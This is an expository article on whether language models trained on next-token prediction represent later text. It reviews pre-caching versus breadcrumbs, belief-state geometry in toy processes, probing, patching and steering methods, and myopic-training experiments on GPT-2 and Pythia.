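# How far language models trained on next-token prediction represent what comes later

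## What next-token training asks of a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers train it on this one task, using an enormous number of documents. To generate text, a program samples one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. No step requires the model to work out how the sentence will end. Researchers have therefore asked whether the computation inside such a model concerns only the next piece or also involves words, moves or results that come later.

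To continue the text "0, 2, 4, 6" with 8, a model needs the last number and the size of the step, and those two facts also determine 10, 12 and 14. Anyone able to read the model's internal state could therefore name the number four places ahead, even though the task requires no planning, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out. The paper also quotes a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The words "a starving" lead naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit", so it would help to choose the last word first and then find words that lead to it. But the finished line doesn't show that the model worked this way, because a model might also write words that are common in such verse and find a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

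### The loss

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example. With a toy vocabulary of four words, their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token is "all", the loss is about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. For a text with T predictions the training loss is the average

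$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t),$$

and gradient descent changes the model's weights in small steps that lower it.

Each term of the sum scores a single token, but the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) derives the same loss from this factorisation. A model with perfect next-token probabilities therefore also has, implicitly, a perfect distribution over continuations of any length. But computing the probability of a ten-token continuation requires multiplying ten predictions, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Having the distribution implicitly does not imply that the model's state at the start of the continuation contains any information about the tenth token.

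During training, the model never continues from its own guesses. The procedure scores each prediction, discards it and supplies the real token, a method usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). This matters for claims about planning because the model's predictions cannot change which words come later in the document. Training can therefore favour preparing for a likely word, but not causing it to appear. When the model writes by itself, every token it produces becomes part of the context, so an internal representation of "rabbit" can help cause both that word and the words leading up to it.

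Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training, and predicting documents is only the first. Developers next train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss. Then they train it on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, using reinforcement learning or a similar method, with a training signal that applies to the whole response at once. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied are instruction-tuned, for instance, so findings about them may not apply to next-token prediction alone.

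### Hidden states and attention

These models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) draw as a row of columns, one for each token. Each column starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position in the text. In the original transformer, this vector had 512 numbers. The vector passes up through 12 to 96 or more layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. A final step uses the last hidden state in each column to compute the probabilities for the next token.

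A layer has two main parts. The feedforward network transforms the vector at each position without reference to any other position. Attention brings in material from elsewhere. One attention head at position i computes a weighted sum over the positions up to i,

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where v_j is a vector derived from the hidden state at position j, and the weight α_ij depends on how well the two positions match. A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, since guessing the next word would be trivial with the word in view. No other component reads across positions. Whatever a later position gets from the hidden states of earlier ones, it gets through attention, and nothing travels the other way.

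Training can reward preparation for later tokens, even though each loss term concerns one token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total loss as a sum over positions. The computation at position i affects the loss on the next token and also the loss at every later position j, because attention carries information from position i to position j. Suppose the hidden state at position 5 holds something that makes the prediction at position 20 easier. Gradient descent then strengthens the computation that put it there, possibly making the prediction at position 5 worse. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. They use "breadcrumbs" for the alternative, in which information that helps predict the next token happens to help predict later ones as well.

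It is not obvious how much information a hidden state should contain beyond what is needed to predict the next token. Studies have repeatedly found extra information, such as the positions of pieces on a game board, including pieces that don't affect which moves are legal next. On certain synthetic tasks, however, earlier work found only the information needed for the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) observe in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that this is a reasonable result to expect.

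### Why "past or future" is the wrong choice

The mask also means that a hidden state at position i depends only on the model's weights and the tokens up to i. The model computes anything the state carries about the future from those inputs, so an experiment can't be used to decide whether that information came from past or future tokens.

Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which could continue with "was too tired", referring to the chicken, or "was too wide", referring to the road. At the word "it", the text has not yet shown which noun is meant, and the hidden state there may carry information about both. That information is both a record of two words already read and a forecast of two ways the sentence could continue.

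The useful question is how much of the inference a model has already done, and in what form it holds the result. Any reader who can add can work out from "0, 2, 4, 6" that 14 comes later. It is more specific to say that a simple formula can compute 14 from the model's hidden state.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four open models write 2,000 stories and another language model mark 23,355 events in them. Each event got one or more labels for whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. A simple classifier, given the hidden state at the end of one event, predicted the types of coming events better than base rates did, for at least four events ahead. It significantly outperformed predictors that used the text alone, but only for the very next event. Jung and colleagues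 add that even there, the text may contain equivalent information that their text-based predictors missed. By the argument above, the text must contain that information, at least for a reader who has the model's weights.

"Later text" can mean many things besides event types. The simplest target is a token a certain number of places ahead, which is easy to check, though anyone could predict many such tokens from set phrases. Other researchers have studied properties of a whole answer, such as its length or number of reasoning steps, but the prompt may already hint at these, as a request for a long story does. In chess or a puzzle, the target may be a move two or three turns ahead, and the rules let experimenters choose positions where the next move makes sense only because of a later one. The target can also be a final result or reward, which some networks are trained on directly. That training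 encourages a network to represent who will win, which next-token training does only if winning shows up in the text.

### Present, prepared, or in use

Each of these targets raises three questions. Is information about the later text present in the hidden state? Did the model learn to compute that information because it helps predict the later text? Does it change what the model does before the later text arrives?

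We can say that a model computes something "for the sake of" later tokens, without making a claim about intentions, if training would not have produced that computation without the influence of losses at later positions. If training would have produced it anyway, its use in predicting the next token is enough to explain it.

A yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. In the number sequence, information about 14 is present, and we need not suppose anything more. Hanna and Ameisen discuss the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation would stop it from writing "Austin" later. They call this forward planning, meaning that an internal representation causes a later word. The case fails their other condition, backward planning, because "Austin" does not shape the words before it.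 The word "is" would follow "Texas" whether or not the model knew the city. It is still a plausible case of preparation, since the city's name does not help predict "is".

After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the noun to come. A representation of "accountant" can therefore change the very next word, so the loss on that word could have produced the representation without any signal from further on. This is backward planning with no need for pre-caching, while the Texas sentence may well involve pre-caching without backward planning. Wu and colleagues look for computation that doesn't help with the current prediction but helps with later ones, whereas Hanna and Ameisen look for a representation of a later word that affects the words being written now. Both papers are about "planning", but a model could do a lot of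 one kind and little of the other. Hanna and Ameisen object in particular to studies that decode a future attribute and call the result a plan, and the number sequence seems enough to prove them right.

### Four methods

A probe is a small model, often a single linear formula, that researchers train to read some property out of another model's hidden states. If it succeeds on new texts, the property can be read from those states, but the model may not use it. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a good score can mislead because the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property, a flexible probe may compute the answer itself, or later layers may not use what the probe found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features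 best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. A bad score does not prove that the property is absent, either.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. An experimenter runs a model on "The capital of Texas is" and on "The capital of France is", then copies the hidden state at "France" into the run about Texas. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state carried something that the model relies on. Patching does not show how the state encoded that information, and if the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it by another route through the network. Patching and probing can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the states at the objects flipped the count, although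 probes recovered little there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but patching had no effect.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to a hidden state h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction is often the average difference between hidden states on two kinds of text, or the weights of a trained probe. If behaviour shifts as expected, the direction has causal influence. But Barez and colleagues warn that steering may act on several features together, or work through a pathway that has little to do with the model's normal mechanism. Jung and colleagues steered one of their four models, OLMo, along a direction that predicted social events. At higher strengths, the share of social events rose or fell as intended, with some loss of quality. The same treatment gave no comparable control over Gemma in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, even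 though Gemma's hidden states had given the best predictions of the four models.

Single numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, perhaps because models represent more features than they have dimensions. Sparse-feature methods train an auxiliary network to rewrite a model's activity as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each stands for one concept. Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders, which imitate the feedforward part of each layer. They label a feature by the texts that activate it most, trace which features feed into which others, and then set a feature to zero or multiply it to test the label. This method can find a feature for "accountant" without anyone having trained a probe for it. However, transcoders only approximate the layers they imitate, and the tracing holds attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out what determines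 which earlier positions the model attends to. This is a significant omission because attention is the only link between positions.

All four methods examine a model after training. They can find information about a later word, and the interventions can show that this information affects the words in between, but none of the methods can show whether the model learned to represent it because of the loss on later tokens. Testing that requires changing the training or following it step by step. Wu and colleagues changed it by training models in which gradients from the loss at one position could not flow back to the hidden states at earlier positions.

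## A small hidden process: what an ideal predictor must keep track of

When a small, known mechanism generates a sequence, one can calculate everything a perfect predictor would have to remember about the sequence so far, though no one can do this for English. One can then look for the result inside a trained transformer. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) did this with mechanisms simple enough to work through by hand.

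One such process emits a random bit, then another random bit, then the exclusive-or of the two, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Then it starts again. Nine symbols of its output might be 011110000.

The first bit of a block doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is. But the first bit is essential for predicting the third, which copies the second if the first was 0 and reverses it if the first was 1. A predictor that discards the first bit can predict the second just as well, but it has to guess the third, which it could otherwise have predicted with certainty.

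The third bit taken alone is also 50/50 after either opening, because it depends on a second bit that has not been generated yet. The two openings differ only in which pairs can follow. After a 0 the next two bits are 00 or 11, and after a 1 they are 01 or 10.

### Belief states

This mechanism is a hidden Markov process. It moves among a fixed set of states and emits a symbol with each move, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. These states belong to the process that produces the text and are distinct from the transformer's hidden states. The exclusive-or process has five states, one for each row of the table below.

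Someone who knows the mechanism but starts watching at an arbitrary moment can't tell which state it is in. The best they can do is give each state a probability. That list of probabilities, given the symbols so far, is the belief state. Write it as a row of numbers η, and let T^(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits the symbol x and moves to state j. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief after each symbol:

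$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The numerator weighs every route by which the process could have emitted x. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. With the matrices that Shai and colleagues give, two updates look like this:

| What the process is about to do | Before any symbol | After 1 | After 1, 1 |
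|---|---|---|---|
| Emit the first random bit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Emit the second bit, after a 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Emit the second bit, after a 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Emit 0, because the bits were equal | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Emit 1, because the bits differed | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| *Probability that the next symbol is 1* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Before the first update, the process has probability 1/3 of being at the beginning of a block. From there it emits a 1 half the time, so 1/6 goes to the row "after a 1". It has probability 1/6 of being about to emit a 1 because its bits differed. In that case it always emits the 1 and returns to the beginning, so the row for the beginning gets 1/6. From each of the two rows for the second bit, the process emits a 1 half the time, which moves 1/12 from one row to "differed" and 1/12 from the other to "equal". These amounts add up to 1/2, and dividing each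 by 1/2 gives the new column.

After seeing one symbol, the observer still gives 50/50 odds for the next one, but the observer's belief about the hidden state has changed. The chance that the next two symbols are both 1 is 1/6 after a 1 and 1/3 after a 0. Shai and colleagues count 36 distinct belief states for this process, and many of them give the same next-symbol probabilities.

### Looking for beliefs in a transformer

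Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences by next-token prediction. The networks had four layers, hidden states of 64 numbers and a context of ten symbols, and they received only the symbols. For every possible input, the researchers calculated the correct belief b and recorded the hidden state a. They then fitted a linear probe, b ≈ Wa + c, by least squares.

Their most striking picture comes from a different process, called Mess3, which has three states and emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and an 85% chance of emitting the symbol that belongs to the state it ends up in. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each symbol's update maps the triangle into a part of itself, and because these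 updates repeat, the correct beliefs for all possible inputs form a fractal. The linear map from the last layer reproduced that fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

The researchers tested whether a linear map from 64 dimensions could fit almost any figure. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the target was the same fractal but each point belonged to the wrong context, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The fractal appeared only gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture.

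But we can't use Mess3 to test whether a network represents anything beyond the next token. Mess3 has three states and three symbols, and the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so a network that computed only those probabilities would contain the same fractal.

The exclusive-or process does separate the two, but no single layer, including the final one, contained the predicted geometry. A linear map recovered it when the researchers joined the hidden states of all the layers at a position into one long vector. They then measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the recovered geometry. The true distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances (R² = 0.95), and the distances between next-symbol probabilities for only 31%. For Mess3, both sets of distances fitted well.

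The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because Shai and colleagues fitted the map to the beliefs, and the long vector gives a linear map many more numbers to work with. The 0.31 is more informative, because it means that the map wasn't just recovering next-symbol probabilities. The shuffling and held-out controls were for Mess3. For the exclusive-or network, Shai and colleagues report that the map's error fell as the training loss fell, which is weaker support than those controls.

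They expected the final layer to lose some of the belief, because the model computes its next-token probabilities there and no longer needs to distinguish beliefs that imply the same probabilities. The model can still use the information at later positions when it is spread across layers, because each layer's attention can read an earlier position's hidden state at that depth.

### Why a next-token predictor would keep the distinction

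If two contexts imply different futures, they will eventually, as more symbols arrive, imply different probabilities for the next one. A predictor that no longer distinguishes the contexts by then will predict that symbol less accurately. Shai and colleagues point to an earlier theorem about recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry forward only a single state. It shows that such a network can predict every next symbol as well as possible only if its state contains everything in the past that bears on the future.

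The theorem does not apply to transformers because attention can read earlier positions. After the second bit of a block, attention can fetch the first bit from the position where it appeared, so no position has to hold a complete summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to add a second training objective, in which each hidden state must help predict the next one. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some distributions there is a next-token predictor whose last hidden state, the one that produces the output, is not a belief state. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly, although its hidden states do not represent the beliefs linearly.

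So the claim that trained transformers contain beliefs in this form rests on experiments, not on mathematical necessity. How they compute these beliefs is a separate question, because the update rule builds each belief from the previous one, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel with a fixed number of layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs until it approximates the result of the step-by-step rule.

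*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a competing hypothesis about larger models. When a model trained on next tokens moves to a new task, it may treat different states as the same if they allow the same next tokens. For example, a model trained on a board game might group positions by their legal moves instead of by where the pieces are. That would be the opposite of what Shai and colleagues found for the exclusive-or process, but both could be true of one network if its middle layers distinguish such states and the new task relies on the last layer.

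### One summary for past and future

Teoh and colleagues give a general definition of a belief state that doesn't mention hidden Markov processes. A quantity b_t computed from the first t tokens is a belief state if, for every function f of the future tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}].$$

Anything about the rest of the sequence can be predicted as well from b_t as from the whole text so far. For an ideal predictor, b_t is both a summary of the past, since it is a function of the past and may discard most of it, and a complete model of the future, since it fixes the probability of every continuation. In the exclusive-or process, for example, knowing that the first bit was 1 is equivalent to knowing that the next two bits will differ.

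Tracking a belief state requires much less than planning, because a belief state need not contain any particular later token. After the first bit of a block, a perfect belief state carries no information about the third bit taken by itself. A probe trained to predict that bit would do no better than chance, even though the hidden state contains everything that can be known at that point about the bits to come.

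Updating a belief state means multiplying and normalising probabilities for the present moment, without simulating what comes next. Finding the probability of a later symbol also requires running the process forward from the current belief and summing over everything that might come in between. A network can hold the belief without doing this extra calculation.

It involves no choice either. When the trained network generates text, it can pick the second bit at random and then write the third bit that follows. A different generator could pick the third bit first and then choose a second bit to fit, which Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning. Both would produce the same distribution of sequences. An accurate belief state is enough for the first method, so finding one in the network gives no reason to suspect backward planning.

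The case of a single first bit is also weak evidence that the network prepares for later tokens, because that bit is the token it has just received. The beliefs after longer contexts take more computation, and losses at later positions may or may not be why the network learned to do it.

### Does the network use its beliefs?

Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs were present in the network but said they had not tested whether the network used them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to steer the same Mess3 network. They changed the last hidden state so that the probe would read out a different belief, then checked whether the next-symbol probabilities shifted to those implied by the new belief.

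An ordinary least-squares probe reproduced the fractal nearly perfectly, but steering with it had almost no effect on the output. This was because 91.5% of its weight lay on a single direction in which the hidden states barely vary, and changing them along that direction hardly affected the output. Least squares can put a huge weight on such a direction if it correlates even slightly with the target. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, recovered the beliefs about forty times less accurately and produced a visibly distorted fractal. Yet its steering error was about a hundred times smaller, and close to that of a method trained directly on the effects of interventions.

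So the network does use something like a belief state, but a coarser one than the famous picture suggests. The test is also limited, because Emneby and colleagues intervened on the final hidden state, which affects only the next token, and in Mess3 the next-token probabilities and the belief are equivalent. They did not test the exclusive-or network, where steering an earlier layer and measuring the effect on the symbol after next would reveal more about look-ahead.

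*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims of this kind. When researchers propose states based on a network's activity, those states must also predict how the process moves from state to state on new data, and intervening on a state must have the effect specific to that state.

### From toy processes to language

Shai and colleagues' processes had three to five states and two or three symbols. Real text has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and an unknown number of things to keep track of. Even for a board game, where the belief state is the position on the board, a list with one probability for every possible position would be far longer than any hidden state. Large models must therefore compress belief states if they represent them.

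A predictor can use fewer dimensions by keeping a separate belief about each independent process. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on five small processes run side by side, with their outputs merged into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. A joint belief over every combination of states needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained transformer's activity lay almost entirely in about 11 dimensions, with the beliefs about different processes in nearly perpendicular directions. Replacing some of the tokens with random ones makes separate beliefs slightly inaccurate, but the network still learned them first and added dimensions only later, if at all. The researchers note that in these processes each belief corresponds one to one with next-token probabilities, so the result shows how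 models arrange beliefs but is not evidence that they represent anything beyond the next token.

Large pretrained models often encounter unfamiliar processes. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) treats this as another case of belief updating. If the training data comes from many sources, an ideal predictor must also infer from the context which source it is reading. In a simple example, each sequence comes from tossing one of several coins with different biases. Each toss gives a little more evidence about which coin is being used, so predictions improve as the sequence gets longer.

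Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the bell curve. When the average suddenly jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions moved to the new average quickly but stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens, which is consistent with uncertainty about the source. In the model's hidden states, the different averages lay along a curved path. Steering the hidden states in a straight line between the ends of this path therefore gave predictions with the wrong spread at the halfway point, and steering along the path worked better.

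*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on hidden Markov sequences placed in their prompts. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe recovered the ideal beliefs almost perfectly, and from the middle layers on, patching the corresponding directions changed the prediction as intended. In the earliest layers, for processes that require combining evidence over a long stretch, the probe succeeded but patching failed even when the researchers replaced the whole hidden state, presumably because later layers could still collect the original evidence from other positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicts these sequences less well, patching failed throughout despite a good probe. Qwen was not computing ideal beliefs either, since an estimate from the last few symbols had the strongest influence on its output. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate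 ideal inference with a limited window, even where a longer memory would lower the loss.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary prose than lists of numbers or symbol sequences. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every twenty tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model of 110 million parameters on this text alone. A linear probe on the new model's hidden states explained about half the variation in the ideal beliefs about which direction was active (R² = 0.49). The probe identified the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to Gemma's own probabilities.

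Most of that success doesn't require knowing how the hidden variable moves. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The original model scored 0.08 higher because it had learned the ring. This advantage disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at the part of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring can't help.

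In ordinary human-written text, no one knows the true hidden states, and the evidence that models track them is thin. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the features of Gemma-2-9B for groups that form a triangle or a similar shape, as probabilities over a few alternatives would. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the next token better as a mixture than any single feature in the group did, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also responded well to steering. It seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person, although the corner for the second person didn't correspond to recognisable text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary because other features of the wording could produce the same shapes. Grammatical person also helps predict the next word, so even a confirmed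 belief about it would not show that the model represents anything beyond the next token.

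## Training with the signal from later tokens cut off

A network trained on the exclusive-or process might keep the first bit of a block because doing so lowers its loss two symbols later, or the bit might simply be left over from when the network read it. A probe could not distinguish these cases. Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations by training the same architecture twice, once normally and once with the loss at each position prevented from influencing what earlier positions learn to compute. If the second model predicts as well as the first, good prediction doesn't require preparing for later tokens.

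### Which loss changes which computation

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To find where the reward for preparation comes from, Wu and colleagues pretend that each position has its own copy, θ₁ at the first position, θ₂ at the second and so on. Take a text with three predictions and write ℓ_j for the loss on the prediction made at position j. Because of the mask, ℓ₁ depends only on θ₁, ℓ₂ depends on θ₁ and θ₂, and ℓ₃ depends on all three. Now make the copies equal again. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

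$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1 + \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2 + \nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3}_{\text{diagonal}} + \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2 + \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3 + \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3}_{\text{off-diagonal}}$$

For a text of any length, this is the sum of ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j over all pairs with i ≤ j. The names come from arranging the terms in a square table with a row for each position's weights and a column for each loss. The term ∇_{θ₁}ℓ₃ shows how to change the computation at position 1 to improve the prediction at position 3. Only off-diagonal terms like this one reward pre-caching.

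Ordinary training adds all the terms together. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient over the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with public checkpoints, and found that the diagonal part was consistently larger, even though a text of 64 tokens has only 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

Myopic training drops the off-diagonal terms of the gradient, through which the loss at later positions affects what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. The model can still read its earlier hidden states, but each position is trained only to improve its own prediction. Anything in those states that helps a later prediction is therefore a breadcrumb, meaning information that was computed for the earlier prediction and happens to be useful again.

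### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

It takes some care to define the ideal result of such training, because the weights are shared. If we simply looked for the shared weights with the lowest loss, the search would also change the earlier positions and so reward preparation again. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed. They call weights θ̃ myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

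Weights θ̃ are myopic if, when every earlier position runs on θ̃, no other weights would do better at the current position. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model of any kind, and the breadcrumbs hypothesis is that this gap is small. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms reaches myopic weights, but the proof assumes, among other things, a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. In practice, they estimate the gap from two training runs.

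A small gap would show that a model can do without pre-caching. It would not show that normally trained models do without it, since such a model might lose some accuracy on each current token, gain about as much on later ones, and end up with the same average. The local myopia bonus is meant to detect this trade. It starts from a normally trained model with weights θ* and asks how much better some other weights could do at the current position, if the original model went on supplying all the earlier hidden states:

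$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta}\sum_i \big[\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\big].$$

Any improvement is accuracy that the original model gave up for the sake of later tokens.

To block the off-diagonal terms, Wu and colleagues had to change only attention. In myopic training, the vector v_j that position i takes from the hidden state h_j at an earlier position becomes

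$$v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{sg}(h_j) \quad \text{for } j < i,$$

where W_V is a matrix of weights and sg, for stop-gradient, leaves the numbers as they are but makes the training program treat them as constants. The vectors that determine how well two positions match get the same treatment. For any given weights, then, the model makes exactly the same predictions as before. The loss at position i can still adjust W_V, which means that the model can learn how to read earlier states. It can't adjust the computation that produced them.

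The researchers used the same altered attention in two other models. To estimate the local bonus, they trained a "local myopic" model that took the states at earlier positions from a frozen, normally trained model. For a baseline, they set everything from earlier positions to zero, so the model could use only the current token.

### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which a small transformer ought to fail without pre-caching. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number x_n, drawn from a bell curve, and a switch z_n that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It must output

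$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

The model only has to copy its input when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the ten previous inputs when the switch is on. At any position n, the value sin(10x_n) doesn't help with the output at n, so no diagonal term trains the model to compute it there.

The two-layer transformer could compute sin(10x_n) at each position in the first layer, then use attention in the second layer to collect and add ten of these values. Without this preparation, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute a complicated function of all ten in one step, which is much harder for a network of the same size. The losses in the table are divided by p because the sum matters only a fraction p of the time. A model that always answers zero would score 1.26.

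| Probability p that the sum is needed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Loss after myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 1, the myopic model learned nothing useful. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no later position will use a given sine, but the network still learned to compute it under normal training. Probe results were consistent with the two-step account. After the first layer, a linear probe could read sin(10x_n) at position n but none of the earlier sines, and after the second layer it could read all of them. The probe itself can't have computed sin(10x) from x, because the correlation between the two is practically zero.

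Wu and colleagues got a similar result with multiplication, a task that wasn't invented for studying transformers. They trained normal and myopic models with GPT-2's architecture on ten million products of numbers with up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the normal model got 99% of the products right and the myopic model got 26%. The digits of the two factors are random, so predicting them requires no multiplication, and only the off-diagonal terms train the model to start computing the product before the equals sign.

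Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. The normal model did better with the longer padding and got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. They suggest that its training didn't reward using the extra positions, and that its attention located the relevant digits less reliably in a longer input. They see a possible safety benefit in myopic training, since a model may be easier to understand if everything it computes at a position serves the next token.

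These tasks show that the off-diagonal terms are strong enough to train a model to pre-cache when a task requires it, but they don't establish how much pre-caching ordinary text requires.

### GPT-2

For text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Model | What it gets from earlier positions | Loss |
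|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hidden states that later losses helped to shape | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Hidden states shaped only by their own predictions | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | Hidden states of the frozen normal model | 3.26 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the normal model did. Access to earlier positions reduces the normal model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction. The local myopia bonus is 0.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size, and that such a model sacrifices almost no current accuracy to improve later accuracy.

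On text from books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the normal one at the start of a sequence, where there was little earlier text, but it soon fell behind as that text grew longer. We would expect this if the normal model uses some of its computation at early positions to help predict later tokens.

Breadcrumbs may be less important than the 94% suggests. Much of the advantage over the baseline must come from seeing the earlier words, which the baseline cannot do. A hidden state carries the identity of its own token whatever else the model computes, and any training method would let later positions read it. It would be more informative to compare the myopic model with one that could see earlier tokens but none of the features computed from them.

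The small bonus is even weaker evidence. A loss can't fall below zero, so the bonus can't exceed the normal model's loss, which is only 0.0074 in the sine task at p = 1. Yet the network in that task depends on pre-caching so heavily that its myopic counterpart did no better than answering zero every time. A model can therefore do a lot of pre-caching and still have a small bonus, because the bonus measures only how much pre-caching worsens the current prediction. The gap of 0.12 is better evidence for breadcrumbs in GPT-2, but it depends on the text as well as the model. Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap for tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under normal training.

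### Larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model normally and one myopically, on the same ten million 64-token sequences from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The gap in loss between the two copies grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. Wu and colleagues describe pre-caching as "non-negligible" in the largest model.

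This trend calls for caution because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started from a published checkpoint that had already undergone ordinary training. This could distort the gap in either direction. Features that the model originally learned for the sake of later tokens may survive a short period of myopic training, which would make the gap too small. But a myopic model may also need more retraining to adapt than the dataset allowed. Part of the gap would then reflect unfinished retraining, and this part might well grow with the size of the model.

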